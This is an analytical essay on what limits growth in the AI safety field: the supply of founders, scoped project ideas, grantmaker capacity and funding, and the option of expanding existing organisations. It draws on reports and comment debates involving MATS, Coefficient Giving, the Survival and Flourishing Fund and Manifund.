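A candidate can be well qualified to run experiments and still be unable to choose an agenda or supervise others, which may explain why Kairos and MATS seem to disagree about researchers. MATS found that organisations mostly want Iterators, its term for people who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the experimental work. In the comments, a member of the MATS team said that most organisations are founded by one Connector with a new agenda, and everyone else iterates. If that is right, an organisation needs many Iterators and perhaps one Connector, so employers'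 current preferences are a poor guide to how many founders the field needs.

The need for managers also depends on an organisation's size. When MATS asked similar questions for its 2024 edition, technical organisations with fewer than ten staff ranked Iterators first, while those with 10 to 30 ranked Amplifiers (people who manage and communicate research) first. A reader of the newer edition asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up and was told that nobody had specifically checked.

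Employers may cause some of their own hiring difficulties. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* argued that AI safety organisations often cannot define what they need, so they write the wrong job requirements and screen out the wrong people. If so, those requirements may partly explain why Kairos describes so few applicants as qualified. Kairos and BlueDot also have a stake in this question, because both went on to recommend their own programmes.

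The bigger problem with all these accounts is that employers know whom they cannot hire but seldom receive applications from would-be founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* looks for solid evidence that the field has too few founders and finds only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information, though its author still guesses that more founders would help. A shortage of leaders can also stay hidden, because a researcher may step in out of duty when an organisation cannot replace its head. Most of the review relies on Ryan Kidd and MATS, as its author admits, so the sources are less independent than their number suggests.

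### Whether ordinary selection can find the rarest researchers

In the comments on the 2018 report, a reader whom others call Eli argued that the most valuable researchers have qualities that no job description captures. Eli's example was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Plenty of people share his knowledge of machine learning, Eli wrote, but few can match his original thinking about AI safety. Eli would have traded huge amounts of the movement's resources for another such person, but had almost no idea how to recruit one. Eli feared that recruiters would select for credentials and technical skill because those are easy to measure.

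Another commenter explained this by noting that when a measure is only loosely related to ability, the highest scorers are usually not the most able people. Suppose that scores and ability both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. (*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that even the best ways of assessing candidates are only moderately correlated with performance.) The top scorer among 1,000 candidates would then have, on average, an ability about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about 50 of the 1,000 reach. The most able candidate would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and would probably not be the top scorer.

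A commenter who had screened applicants in financial trading and in AI research disagreed with Eli. The commenter wrote that safety research close to machine learning requires much the same skills as the rest of machine learning, and that the differences show up fairly clearly in a person's past work and in conversation. Screening always involves guesswork, the commenter said, but it is easier in AI than in trading, where confidentiality agreements hide what candidates have done. The commenter also thought it was too early to call the ability extremely rare, since few people with PhD-level research experience in relevant fields were working on AI safety at the time.

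The reply is convincing about good researchers but less so about people who might open up a whole subfield. Past work can identify someone who has already had original ideas and a chance to develop them, but it is less useful for judging someone who has spent three years on another person's agenda. Eli conceded that this commenter could probably spot the right people, but doubted that anyone could turn that skill into a system that works at scale.

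MATS's interviews suggest a similar limit. Employers give most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust, and they complain that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show who can work independently. So the ability is visible mainly to people who work closely with the candidate. A funder who cannot tell in advance which founders are exceptional has some reason to let more people try on small budgets, as long as failures do little harm.

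### From a title on a list to a scoped project

Kairos and Constellation write that there is no shortage of project ideas. They are clearly right if a title such as "Better reporting of AI incidents" counts as an idea. A scoped project on that subject would define an incident, name the organisations that would submit reports and the officials who would use them, and set out the staff, the cost and the results that would make the team stop. It would also have the support of people who know the existing databases and think another one is worth building.

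*What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* says that collections of research questions often leave out how important each question is relative to the others, who would be suited to it, what smaller questions it contains, where to find earlier work and how an answer would make a difference. A commenter suggested that newcomers stop adding projects to the lists and instead assemble teams and make concrete plans. The commenter argued that a project needs a sharp and timely idea, a reliable team that is available and committed, money, outside expertise and often political capital, and that increasing the supply of projects is therefore vastly harder than increasing the supply of money.

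The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation announced alongside their claim, also includes time for scoping. It gives each participant ideas, mentors and a budget, and sets aside the first few weeks for writing and refining project pitches. One suggested project is a shared fund to pay for independent researchers' computing. Whoever takes it on must first work out whether the researchers need a computing cluster at all.

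Some important subjects are at an even earlier stage. Todd pointed to problems that would remain even if developers succeeded in aligning AI, such as how to deploy it. He thought some of these could be very important, but that most could not yet absorb many people. An able founder who chose one would have to do much of the research before knowing what organisation to build.

This is the best evidence for a shortage of ideas, but the underlying shortage may be of people. MATS's interviewees described "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. If only a few senior researchers have it, the people who could turn titles into projects are the same people everyone wants as mentors.

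### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

A more pessimistic possibility is that early researchers already found the best ideas. *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?* (OscarD, 2025) tests this on *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic collection about the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. OscarD read at least part of every essay as if advising the head of a large organisation, looking for ideas that were both new and important enough to change what the organisation does.

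None of the 30 essays after the introduction clearly passed. OscarD judged that 4 restated ideas already in print, 12 started from moral or factual assumptions too different from OscarD's own, and 14 were interesting but had little practical use. Seven received an honourable mention. OscarD listed existential risk itself, the moral importance of digital minds, and patient philanthropy (investing money now to give more later) among earlier ideas that would have passed.

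OscarD thought the most likely explanation was that such books exist to give a new field academic credibility. Another was that new ideas appear first in blog posts and working papers. The third was that discoveries have become harder, but OscarD called the book "only a fairly small piece of evidence" for this. The book may be even weaker evidence than that, because there was no earlier collection to compare it with, and a reader with different moral views would have passed or failed different essays. One commenter also had the impression that longtermist ideas are harder to find than in about 2017, but did not think the book added much support for it.

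Economists have much better data for other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple relation used in many models of long-run growth:

growth = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and colleagues report falling research productivity everywhere they looked. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less to growth. In their best-known case, computer chips, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

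How much of this carries over to existential-risk research is unclear, because the field has no equivalent of chip density and is much younger than the semiconductor industry. If its productivity is falling too, an average new project will achieve less than an early one did. But the chip industry kept up its pace by adding researchers, and it had work for all of them. OscarD's test also sets a bar that most good research never meets, because one idea that redirects a field can give its researchers decades of work. AI control, for example, needs many experiments even if nobody ever has another idea as important.

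Researchers who think ideas are plentiful can point to research agendas that are taking people on now. An announcement posted by Topaz, a co-founder of Kairos, lists more than 130 research projects in the spring 2026 round of SPAR, the part-time mentoring programme. MATS found strong demand for people to carry out existing agendas. This shows that there is work left to do, but it is weaker evidence of openings for founders, because participants join projects that somebody else has already thought of and agreed to supervise.

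### When the value of an idea depends on who takes it on

Suppose a project's value is the quality of its idea multiplied by the skill of its founder, and a funder backs any project worth 12 or more. The numbers are invented.

| Idea | Founder | Value | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | Yes |

In the first row, the funder sees a weak application. Either a stronger founder or a better idea would have led to one more project starting, so the funder could truthfully blame either one. We therefore cannot infer from rejected applications whether founders or ideas are scarce.

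In real projects, the idea is often hard to separate from the person leading it. A Connector who founds an organisation brings an agenda that nobody else may be able to carry out. A project that Coefficient Giving has reshaped around the person recruited for it may be just as hard to hand to someone else. Experts asked to endorse a plan may have a particular leader in mind, or may refuse because they cannot think of one.

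Observing a group of able founders with no project would help to separate the two explanations. These founders would need to have passed a serious assessment, have guaranteed salaries, and have searched for, say, six months without finding anything that they and independent experts thought worth starting. Incubators that count both their qualified founders and the ideas that survive scrutiny come closest to observing this. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports no known case of an AI safety incubator publishing information about a scarcity of promising founders, and asks incubators to say whether they struggle to find such people or have more than they can use.

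If proposals endorsed by experts still lack a leader after a search, that would suggest leaders are scarce. Each proposal should have a full plan and a budget, and the experts should endorse it before they know who might run it. A search that fails at an ordinary nonprofit salary would be weak evidence, so the funder should also try a higher one. That would directly test the belief of a commenter on *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* that offering a lot more money produces little additional supply.

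A funder could also take ten scoped plans and ten potential founders and ask assessors to rate every pairing. If the ratings vary mostly with the founder, better founders would help more than better plans. If they vary mostly with the plan, the money is better spent on scoping. If many founders are rated well for one plan and poorly for the rest, matching founders to plans matters more than improving either. The ratings would be forecasts, and assessors who already believe that founders matter most would tend to rate the pairings in a way that supports that belief.

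Funders that headhunt founders could record why candidates decline, which may be the easiest evidence to collect. A candidate who thinks the project is sound but prefers their present job is evidence of a shortage of willing founders. If a candidate who knows the subject declines because they think the project would achieve little, that is evidence that the idea was weaker than it looked on the list.

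## The case that grant assessment or money is the constraint

A founder with a worked-out plan still needs someone to pay for it. Funders may have no money left, or they may have plenty of money but nobody with the time and knowledge to judge the plan. Applicants can't easily tell which, because both lead to a rejection or a long silence. New donations help if funders are short of money, but if they lack assessors, the extra money goes unspent until someone can judge more plans.

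### Telling the two shortages apart

If money is the constraint, assessors approve more proposals than they can pay for. This happened in 2023 at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on long-term risks. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* reports that the fund's managers were unsure how much money they would receive, so they put on hold roughly the weakest 40 percent of the proposals that had cleared their bar. They had already assessed these proposals, so a donation could have paid for more projects immediately. In *The grant decision boundary*, the fund later published disguised versions of proposals it had narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research. The fund told donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

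If a funder has too few assessors, money sits unspent while proposals wait. Coefficient Giving's staff describe their own position in 2026 this way. Money can still be the constraint at other funders, because one funder's surplus doesn't help people who apply to another. A funder can also have enough money and assessors but receive few proposals worth backing, in which case more of either wouldn't help much.

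### The vetting argument of 2019

The argument that assessment holds projects back dates back to at least 2019, when an anonymous post, *EA is vetting-constrained*, made it about effective altruism as a whole. Its author was puzzled that the movement had billions of dollars while many talented people could not find work in it. The author estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to hire them, and personally knew at least five of the founders. Yet most of the grants the author looked at went to safe, established organisations.

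Grantmakers might have assessed the new organisations and decided they weren't good enough, or they might have had too few staff to assess them and so avoided the risk of funding them. The author thought both were partly true but stressed the lack of staff, arguing that it would be very surprising if every established organisation did better work per extra dollar than every new one.

The direct evidence was two anecdotes. One funder interviewed a start-up, turned it down and explained that it lacked the expertise to evaluate projects on existential risk and relied heavily on references. Another start-up approached at least four funders, but three of them deferred to the fourth, so its funding depended on that one decision. The fourth funder postponed the decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and said it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

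The funders who replied in the comments knew more about the applications. The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build the effective altruism movement, had just received far fewer proposals than expected in an application round. The fund accepted perhaps a quarter of them. The manager was fairly confident that about half fell short and that the remaining quarter were borderline. Investigating the borderline cases tended to confirm the first impression. A year later, the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per round. Its manager concluded that it needed mentoring and outreach more than assessors, but noted that other areas might differ.

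Claire Zabel, then at Open Philanthropy, thought the diagnosis was roughly right but too narrow. She wrote that grantmakers had already made some of the easy grants, so each further one took more effort to check, advise, refocus or find. Jan Kulveit expected extra staff at funders to help less than one might think, because hard cases still end up with the same few senior experts. Another commenter replied that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the fields they invest in and rely heavily on the strength of the founding team. Relying on the team works better for a training programme than for a research agenda, as the commenter partly conceded.

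One reader pointed out that whether there are too few assessors depends on how sure funders want to be before they fund a project. No amount of vetting would make them nearly certain, and they would need none if they were willing to fund anything. The reader suspected that funders' standards were too high, as did the post's author, who had stayed anonymous to protect projects that depended on the same funders.

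### The 2026 case for more grantmakers

By 2026 funders had far more money to give away. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide, or 70 to 90 counting programme leaders and advisers. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. By November 2026 Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams alone, so 30 now looks too low unless many of them do other work.

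Hazell had just spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. He also argues that more grantmakers would bring in more money, since donors give more readily when someone can find and check good opportunities. By his rough count, the funder's programme staff for global catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, but he thinks the money that could go to AI safety is growing quite a bit faster.

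Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving made the argument more forcefully that May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. He thought a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Hiring rounds often end with fewer hires than planned, so when a strong candidate declines, he wrote, there is often one fewer grantmaker and the money stays in an account for another year.

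The $30 million is the amount a grantmaker handles, but probably less than that would go unspent without the hire, since colleagues would make the most obvious grants. Muehlhauser also expects most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and searching for founders, which move much less money per hour than renewals.

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team comes closer to offering a before-and-after comparison. Jake Mendel (2025) reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the team tripled in a year, to three grant investigators, and that its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. He thinks impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the number of assessors had not been limiting the team's grants, tripling it should have made less difference. But the funder was also rapidly increasing its AI spending,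 which may have caused both the hiring and the grants, and the team was judging the impact of its own work.

Mendel, Muehlhauser and Hazell all had a stake in the argument. Mendel and Muehlhauser were advertising jobs on their own teams. Hazell was about to join the Astralis Foundation, another funder, and recommended both it and Coefficient Giving as places to apply. He had also worked on Muehlhauser's team, so his account and Muehlhauser's partly describe the same queue of proposals. Both men could see that queue, which outsiders could not, but neither published a count of the proposals in it.

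### Why the funder finds it hard to hire

Muehlhauser extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. The jobs eventually attracted more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection letter that a commenter shared under his post. The commenter took this as proof that the bottleneck did not exist. It could equally mean that few of the 1,500 could do the job, since candidates needed experience in the field and convincing proposals for new projects.

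The shortage of grant assessors is partly the same shortage of senior people that limits research teams. When a reader asked why the funder did not hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes does, but that it hires nobody below a high bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. The reader replied that it should then hire more managers, but according to Hazell, those are the people it struggles to find. He wrote that bright young applicants are plentiful, while people with about six years' experience who can manage others and build a team are much scarcer. He added that organisations are cautious about giving new staff influence over large sums, because a busy manager cannot quickly check a judgement about a grant. He also wrote that Coefficient Giving has probably hired too slowly.

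Manifund noted that by mid-October 2026 Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles. Coefficient Giving may have met its needs in its spring hiring round, or it may have hired as many people as its managers could supervise.

### Active grantmaking costs more staff time

In passive grantmaking, most of the work begins when an application arrives. The assessor reads it, investigates the team, writes a recommendation for senior colleagues, and may also reshape the proposal. Mendel says a researcher asked him for $10,000 for computing. He urged the researcher to think bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant and eventually to Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct.

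Active grantmaking starts before anyone has applied, so the grantmaker first has to learn enough about an area to decide what it lacks.

| | Passive grantmaking | Active grantmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An application or renewal | A gap the funder has identified |
| Main tasks | Investigate the plan and team, suggest changes, recommend a decision | Study the area, design a project, find and persuade a founder, help launch it |
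| Staff time per dollar | Lower, especially for renewals | Far higher |
| Why it can fail | Few good applications, or no time to read them | A misjudged gap, or no suitable founder who agrees |

Open calls and active grantmaking compete for the same staff. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran an open call for AI governance that invited short expressions of interest in six subject areas. It could pass strong ones to Good Ventures or to more than 20 other donors. Muehlhauser explains that the funder closed the call to free staff time for active grantmaking, because many critical gaps, which it has listed publicly, were attracting no good applications and he expects advanced AI sooner than before. He would have preferred enough staff for both. The closure also removed a route to funding for founders whose ideas the funder had not thought of.

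Muehlhauser accepts that founders are also scarce, but argues in a footnote that grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time searching. He writes that much of the team's success came from people outside its immediate networks. If he is right, a shortage of founders is itself a reason to hire grantmakers. How strong a reason depends on how much staff time it takes to find each founder, which probably rises as staff approach people who are less suitable or more attached to their present jobs. Muehlhauser gives no figures for how many searches the team began, how many led to a launch, or how long each took.

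Aaron Scher, a commenter, thought additional grantmakers were worth hiring only if active grantmaking works. He judged that Coefficient Giving has plenty of money but few strong applicants, so more people to assess applications would have little to do. He expected active grantmaking to be very hard, as most field-building is, and had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in it. Another commenter agreed that it was an open question whether active grantmaking works, but thought several existing organisations were arguably successes of the approach.

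Scher's description fits Muehlhauser's account better than Hazell's. Muehlhauser stresses gaps that attract no good applications, while Hazell stresses good applications that nobody has time to read. Both accounts can be true of different areas of the same team's work. But a funder with many sound proposals waiting could spend more by reading them, without first finding founders.

### Why known organisations still lack money

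In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, the writer Scott Alexander asked why well-known organisations still need money if it is sitting idle for lack of assessors. He named five that he thought could each usefully absorb another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that either this kind of grantmaking works and is easy, so Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it is hard and the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm.

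Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation can still be short of money:

- It wants other funders besides Coefficient Giving, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than the funder requires per dollar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and the funder cannot reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for a renewal or expansion, and nobody will have time to look at it soon.

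Only the last two reasons describe a shortage of assessment. An organisation that wants more independence needs money from other donors, which more staff at Coefficient Giving would not provide. An organisation below the required return has effectively been turned down. Muehlhauser did not comment on each of the five groups, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall each reason explains. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the previous year.

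Muehlhauser thought many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees were cases of this kind, and that its assessors sometimes lacked unfavourable information his team had. He added that nearly all the fund's grants respond to applications, whereas his team needs people to create new projects. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that the work is easy, but it weakens the view that the money only needs someone to approve it. A temporary assessor could help if sound organisations are just waiting for a renewal.

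### How many grantmakers are enough

Marcus Abramovitch, who has made grants part-time through Manifund, approached the question with arithmetic. Extrapolating from published estimates, he put the AI safety field at about 1,400 full-time workers. He took 50 grantmakers from Hazell's range:

1,400 workers ÷ 50 grantmakers = 28 workers per grantmaker

If an average organisation has ten staff, a figure Abramovitch got by asking an AI model, each grantmaker looks after about three organisations. He expected a grantmaker to manage many more, especially since many grants are renewals and many of the 1,400 people work for companies or governments and need no grant. A reader familiar with space technology and government subsidies agreed that 28 people per grantmaker was low compared with other fields.

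A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison is with people who could work on AI safety if funded. Much of the team's work aims to bring such people in, so counting only those already employed leaves out its main purpose. The grantmaker added that renewals can also take time because staff help grantees expand, hire and plan.

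Abramovitch conceded only that recruiting newcomers takes longer. He argued that the current ratio of grantmakers to workers must carry some information, because if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. He considered potential workers a poor denominator because on some views they include nearly everybody. He also argued that a surplus of money does not by itself justify more grantmakers, and that it might be a reason for grantmakers to move into research or found something.

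The ratio can show that a field has far too many assessors, but 28 is not extreme enough to be conclusive. It is also an average, and whether to hire another grantmaker depends on what that person would add. A grantmaker who finds a founder whose organisation employs 20 people who would not otherwise work on AI risk is worth hiring, even if the field already seems to have plenty of grantmakers. But if the founder would have started the organisation anyway, even a ratio of 100 would not justify the hire.

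### Investigating less thoroughly

A commenter with some experience of incubation asked why Coefficient Giving does not investigate each grant less deeply. An invented example shows when this would be worthwhile. Suppose 100 proposals arrive, each for $100,000. Forty would each do $300,000 worth of good, 55 would achieve nothing, and 5 would each do $500,000 worth of harm. Staff have time either to investigate 30 thoroughly and judge them all correctly, or to review 90 quickly with an 80% chance of judging each one correctly.

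| Method | Proposals funded | Good done | Cost of grants | Harm done | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, 30 proposals | 12 | $3.6m | $1.2m | 0 | $2.4m |
| Quick, 90 proposals | about 40 | $8.6m | $4.0m | $0.5m | about $4.2m |
| None, fund all 100 | 100 | $12m | $10m | $2.5m | –$0.5m |

Quick reviews do better here because they reach many more good proposals. Thorough investigation would be better if each harmful project did more than about $2.5 million of damage. It would also be better if the funder could afford only 12 grants, because it would then matter that quick reviews send more than a quarter of the money to projects that should not get it. The case for lower rigour is therefore strongest where money is plentiful, assessors are scarce and failures do little harm. A training course may meet these conditions, but research that could help someone make a weapon does not.

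Hazell replied to the commenter in June 2026 that his impression was that AI safety funders had already become less demanding about investigations than a year earlier. But less rigorous investigation doesn't help fill gaps that attract no applications. It also doesn't remove the legal and administrative overhead, which, as another commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out, rises with the number of grants, however small each one is.

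### Temporary and part-time assessors

A funder can also bring in people temporarily who already know the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned for six assessors, whom it calls Recommenders, to allocate $10 million to $20 million in the main track of its 2026 round. Two further tracks emphasise freedom and fairness. In 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, an organisation's total was the sum of the tracks' recommendations and an amount from a synthetic average recommender, so a proposal that did not impress one group could still get money from another.

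Across all three tracks, the 2026 round had twelve part-time assessors and recommended $63 million in 115 grants, according to Manifund. If each assessor worked for one or two months, as Alexander describes, together they did at most two years of work and recommended at least $30 million per year of work. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion comes to about $23 million for each of the 43 people on its AI teams. The comparison favors the temporary assessors because it leaves out the permanent staff who run the process, and because the fund does little active grantmaking. Still, it suggests that a field can assess applications on a large scale without hiring many full-time grantmakers.

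Moskovitz, whose money Coefficient Giving mainly distributes, provided $29 million of the $63 million. This somewhat supports Hazell's view that assessors attract money, though Moskovitz might otherwise have given it another way.

The method was slow. Applications closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations more than five months later, on 30 September. The head of the company that runs the process acknowledged that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications that assessors recommended had not gone forward. For urgent needs, the fund has about 40 people who can each approve grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 without waiting for the round.

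Part-time grantmaking could also draw on people who would not take a full-time post. A critic of Coefficient Giving's technical grants commented on Mendel's post that they had sent the funder the names of about ten people who understand alignment deeply. Many of them did not want to leave research but were interested in making grants part-time.

*Regranting in 2026* gives Manifund's best example of what part-time assessors can find. In August 2023 Abramovitch, Ryan Kidd and two others gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if the early grant had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total. The example shows that part-time assessors can spot something a larger funder later wants, but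 not that their typical grant does well, because Manifund picked its most successful case. The valuation is also based on another funder's decision rather than on research results.

### What happens to applicants

Two research funds each accepted fewer than one in ten applications in their first rounds. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's international research fund, the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications. Staff assessed all of them, shortlisted 101, and worked with those applicants to improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on AI systems that accept correction, made eight grants from more than 100 applications, according to Manifund.

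| Programme | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Meta Fund, around 2019 | Not published | Not published | About 25% |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | Over 100 | 8 | Under 8% |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 round | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |

A low acceptance rate could equally be explained by a shortage of money, a shortage of assessors or a large number of weak proposals. The grantmaking.ai round is more informative because its reviewers endorsed 58 proposals that went unfunded when the $1 million ran out. Together with the proposals the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold in 2023, this suggests that money for small grants can run short even while the largest funder cannot spend all it has.

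Figures for waiting times are harder to find. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* reports that the fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but the mean over its whole history was 54 days because a few applicants waited a very long time. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 wrote to the fund twice over the next four months and got no reply. The fund made almost eight times as many grants in the year to March 2023 (263) as in 2020 (34), but it could no longer answer urgent applications reliably.

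In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million in grants and tried to limit the work for both applicants and staff. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to respond within two weeks.

None of these funders has published what became of the projects it rejected. If many went ahead with other money and did well, assessors were turning away good work. If most founders gave up, the rejections may have stopped projects from starting, though not necessarily valuable ones. If the projects went ahead and achieved little, the assessors were probably right. In 2019 two commenters on *EA is vetting-constrained* wanted funders to share applications they had not funded, and one spent about five months trying to arrange this with a single grant programme. The usual objection was that a second funder might then back something the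 first had good reason to refuse. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors use the same part-time assessors, now imports applications from three other grant programmes. If it records which applications were rejected earlier and tracks those it funds despite the rejection, the results could begin to show how often funders turn down good proposals.

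## The case for enlarging existing organisations instead

An organisation that already has staff, money and a reputation can take on a new project without anyone having to recruit a founder or judge an unknown one. People who favour this route think an additional researcher or dollar usually achieves more in an existing organisation than in a new one.

### What an existing team already has

In 2023 Ben Snodin led the team at Rethink Priorities that published 20 project ideas and looked for outsiders to found some of them. He later wrote that the projects his team considered often didn't really need incubating, but needed someone to convince an existing team to work on them. He gave a new research agenda as an example. He thought this was a feature of work on AI risk.

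An existing laboratory already has the managers and computing power that a research agenda needs, as well as colleagues who can spot the flaws in an experiment. A new organisation has to find all of these one at a time.

An anonymous commenter on Snodin's post similarly thought that projects probably start more effectively where people already share infrastructure, as in a large think tank, because a small team would otherwise have to assemble networks, money, expertise and a track record by itself. People who know how to incubate projects could take their skills to such places. Both Snodin and the commenter said they had little confidence in these views.

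Funders also know more about organisations they have already funded. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's AI teams give special attention to expanding their best past grantees. A staff member added in the comments that grantmakers also encourage grantees to enter new areas. For example, a colleague worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing information security problems, and Heron then set up new programmes to address them, so the funder didn't have to find a founder first.

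Some programmes already have more good applicants than they can take. Ryan Kidd of MATS said on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety* that 275 mentors had applied for one summer programme and that MATS rejected about 80 percent of them. He estimated that 100 to 150 of those rejected met its standard, and he has passed their names to other training programmes. Those programmes could take on some of these mentors without anyone founding a new one.

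### Doing it yourself or handing it over

Buhl, the commenter who asked why Coefficient Giving doesn't investigate grants less deeply, has done some incubator work. In the same May 2026 comment, Buhl suggested as a rule of thumb that founding one thing yourself usually achieves more than getting other people to found a couple. Buhl's reasons were that it is hard to convey a vision and hard to find someone talented enough who isn't already doing something equally good or better.

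If "a couple" means two, the rule implies that a project you hand to someone else adds, on average, less than half as much value as one you lead, after subtracting what that person would otherwise have done. Some funders told Snodin of a similar worry in 2023, that founders might do better with ideas they had developed themselves.

Buhl was comparing two ways of founding something, so the rule doesn't directly favour larger organisations. It does favour them when a team has worked out an idea and has the people to carry it out, because the vision then stays with those who had it. The rule is limited because one person can lead only one or two projects, while someone good at recruiting founders can keep doing it year after year. Coefficient Giving's success in recruiting founders may be an example, but without figures nobody can check Buhl's discount against it.

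### Whether founders need a strategy of their own

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote the longest critical reply to *AI safety undervalues founders*. He argued that founders in AI safety, much more than commercial founders, need their own understanding of which problems matter. Without customers to correct it, a safety organisation can pursue a poor plan for years if its funders like the plan, so its leader has to notice the mistake. Habryka expected that young people encouraged to found "something in AI safety" would mostly end up selling large AI companies training tasks loosely connected to safety, and he guessed this would make things worse.

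He also rejected Kidd's argument that the field needs founders in order to grow. He wrote that anyone who only wants growth can join a large employer such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR, which can absorb a great many people. He was not recommending this, since he thinks joining many of these employers would have quite bad consequences. He agreed that many more people should found organisations, as long as they have shown good strategic judgement by writing in public or by working for a long time under someone who has it.

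Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field by starting a research organisation or training programme than by joining one of those employers. He knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that sold training tasks, against about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that selling training tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within two years. Kidd's count is some evidence that founders rarely go wrong in the way Habryka feared, but an organisation that promotes safety can still achieve little.

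Neel Nanda partly agreed with Habryka. He recommends founding an organisation only after some experience in the field, because a founder constantly has to make hard judgements and has no mentor to defer to. He struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without a highly experienced co-founder. Kidd thought people learn founding mainly by doing, and pointed out that Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. That is a good reason to take a chance on someone, but MATS was offering Nanda a place in a programme that other people ran, not asking him to found an organisation.

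Weak feedback is a problem for established organisations too. Another commenter wrote that safety nonprofits take their direction mainly from funders, AI companies and what people in the San Francisco Bay Area consider prestigious. These pressures don't disappear as an organisation ages, and a large one with a poor strategy wastes more people's work. Habryka's argument therefore favours an existing organisation only when its leaders understand the problem better than the would-be founder. He doubts they always do, and thinks the biggest problem at MATS is that almost none of its staff are great researchers.

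### What a new organisation can do better

Large organisations need layers of management. Suppose 36 researchers need one manager for every six. In a single organisation, they have six team leaders and a director, and a team leader who wants to try a new agenda has to persuade the director. If they split into six organisations, they have six heads, who can each decide alone. But each head also has to raise money and handle accounts and hiring, which one director and a small office could do for everyone in a single organisation.

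Existing organisations may also have less management skill than the argument for enlarging them assumes. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, Habryka said he was very confident that almost everyone around him was making up management as they went along. He had found it hard to get advice on how to hire a lot of people without destroying an organisation.

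Growth can change what an organisation does well. Habryka thought the typical MATS participant had got worse over several cohorts, and claimed that by the end of a programme half of them could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this claim was incorrect and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen, though he had no charts ready to share. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had slipped a little, having met fewer very impressive people in the eighth but also fewer very incompetent ones. MATS may have become better at finding capable engineers and worse at finding people with a view of the whole problem. A new programme could select participants differently from the start.

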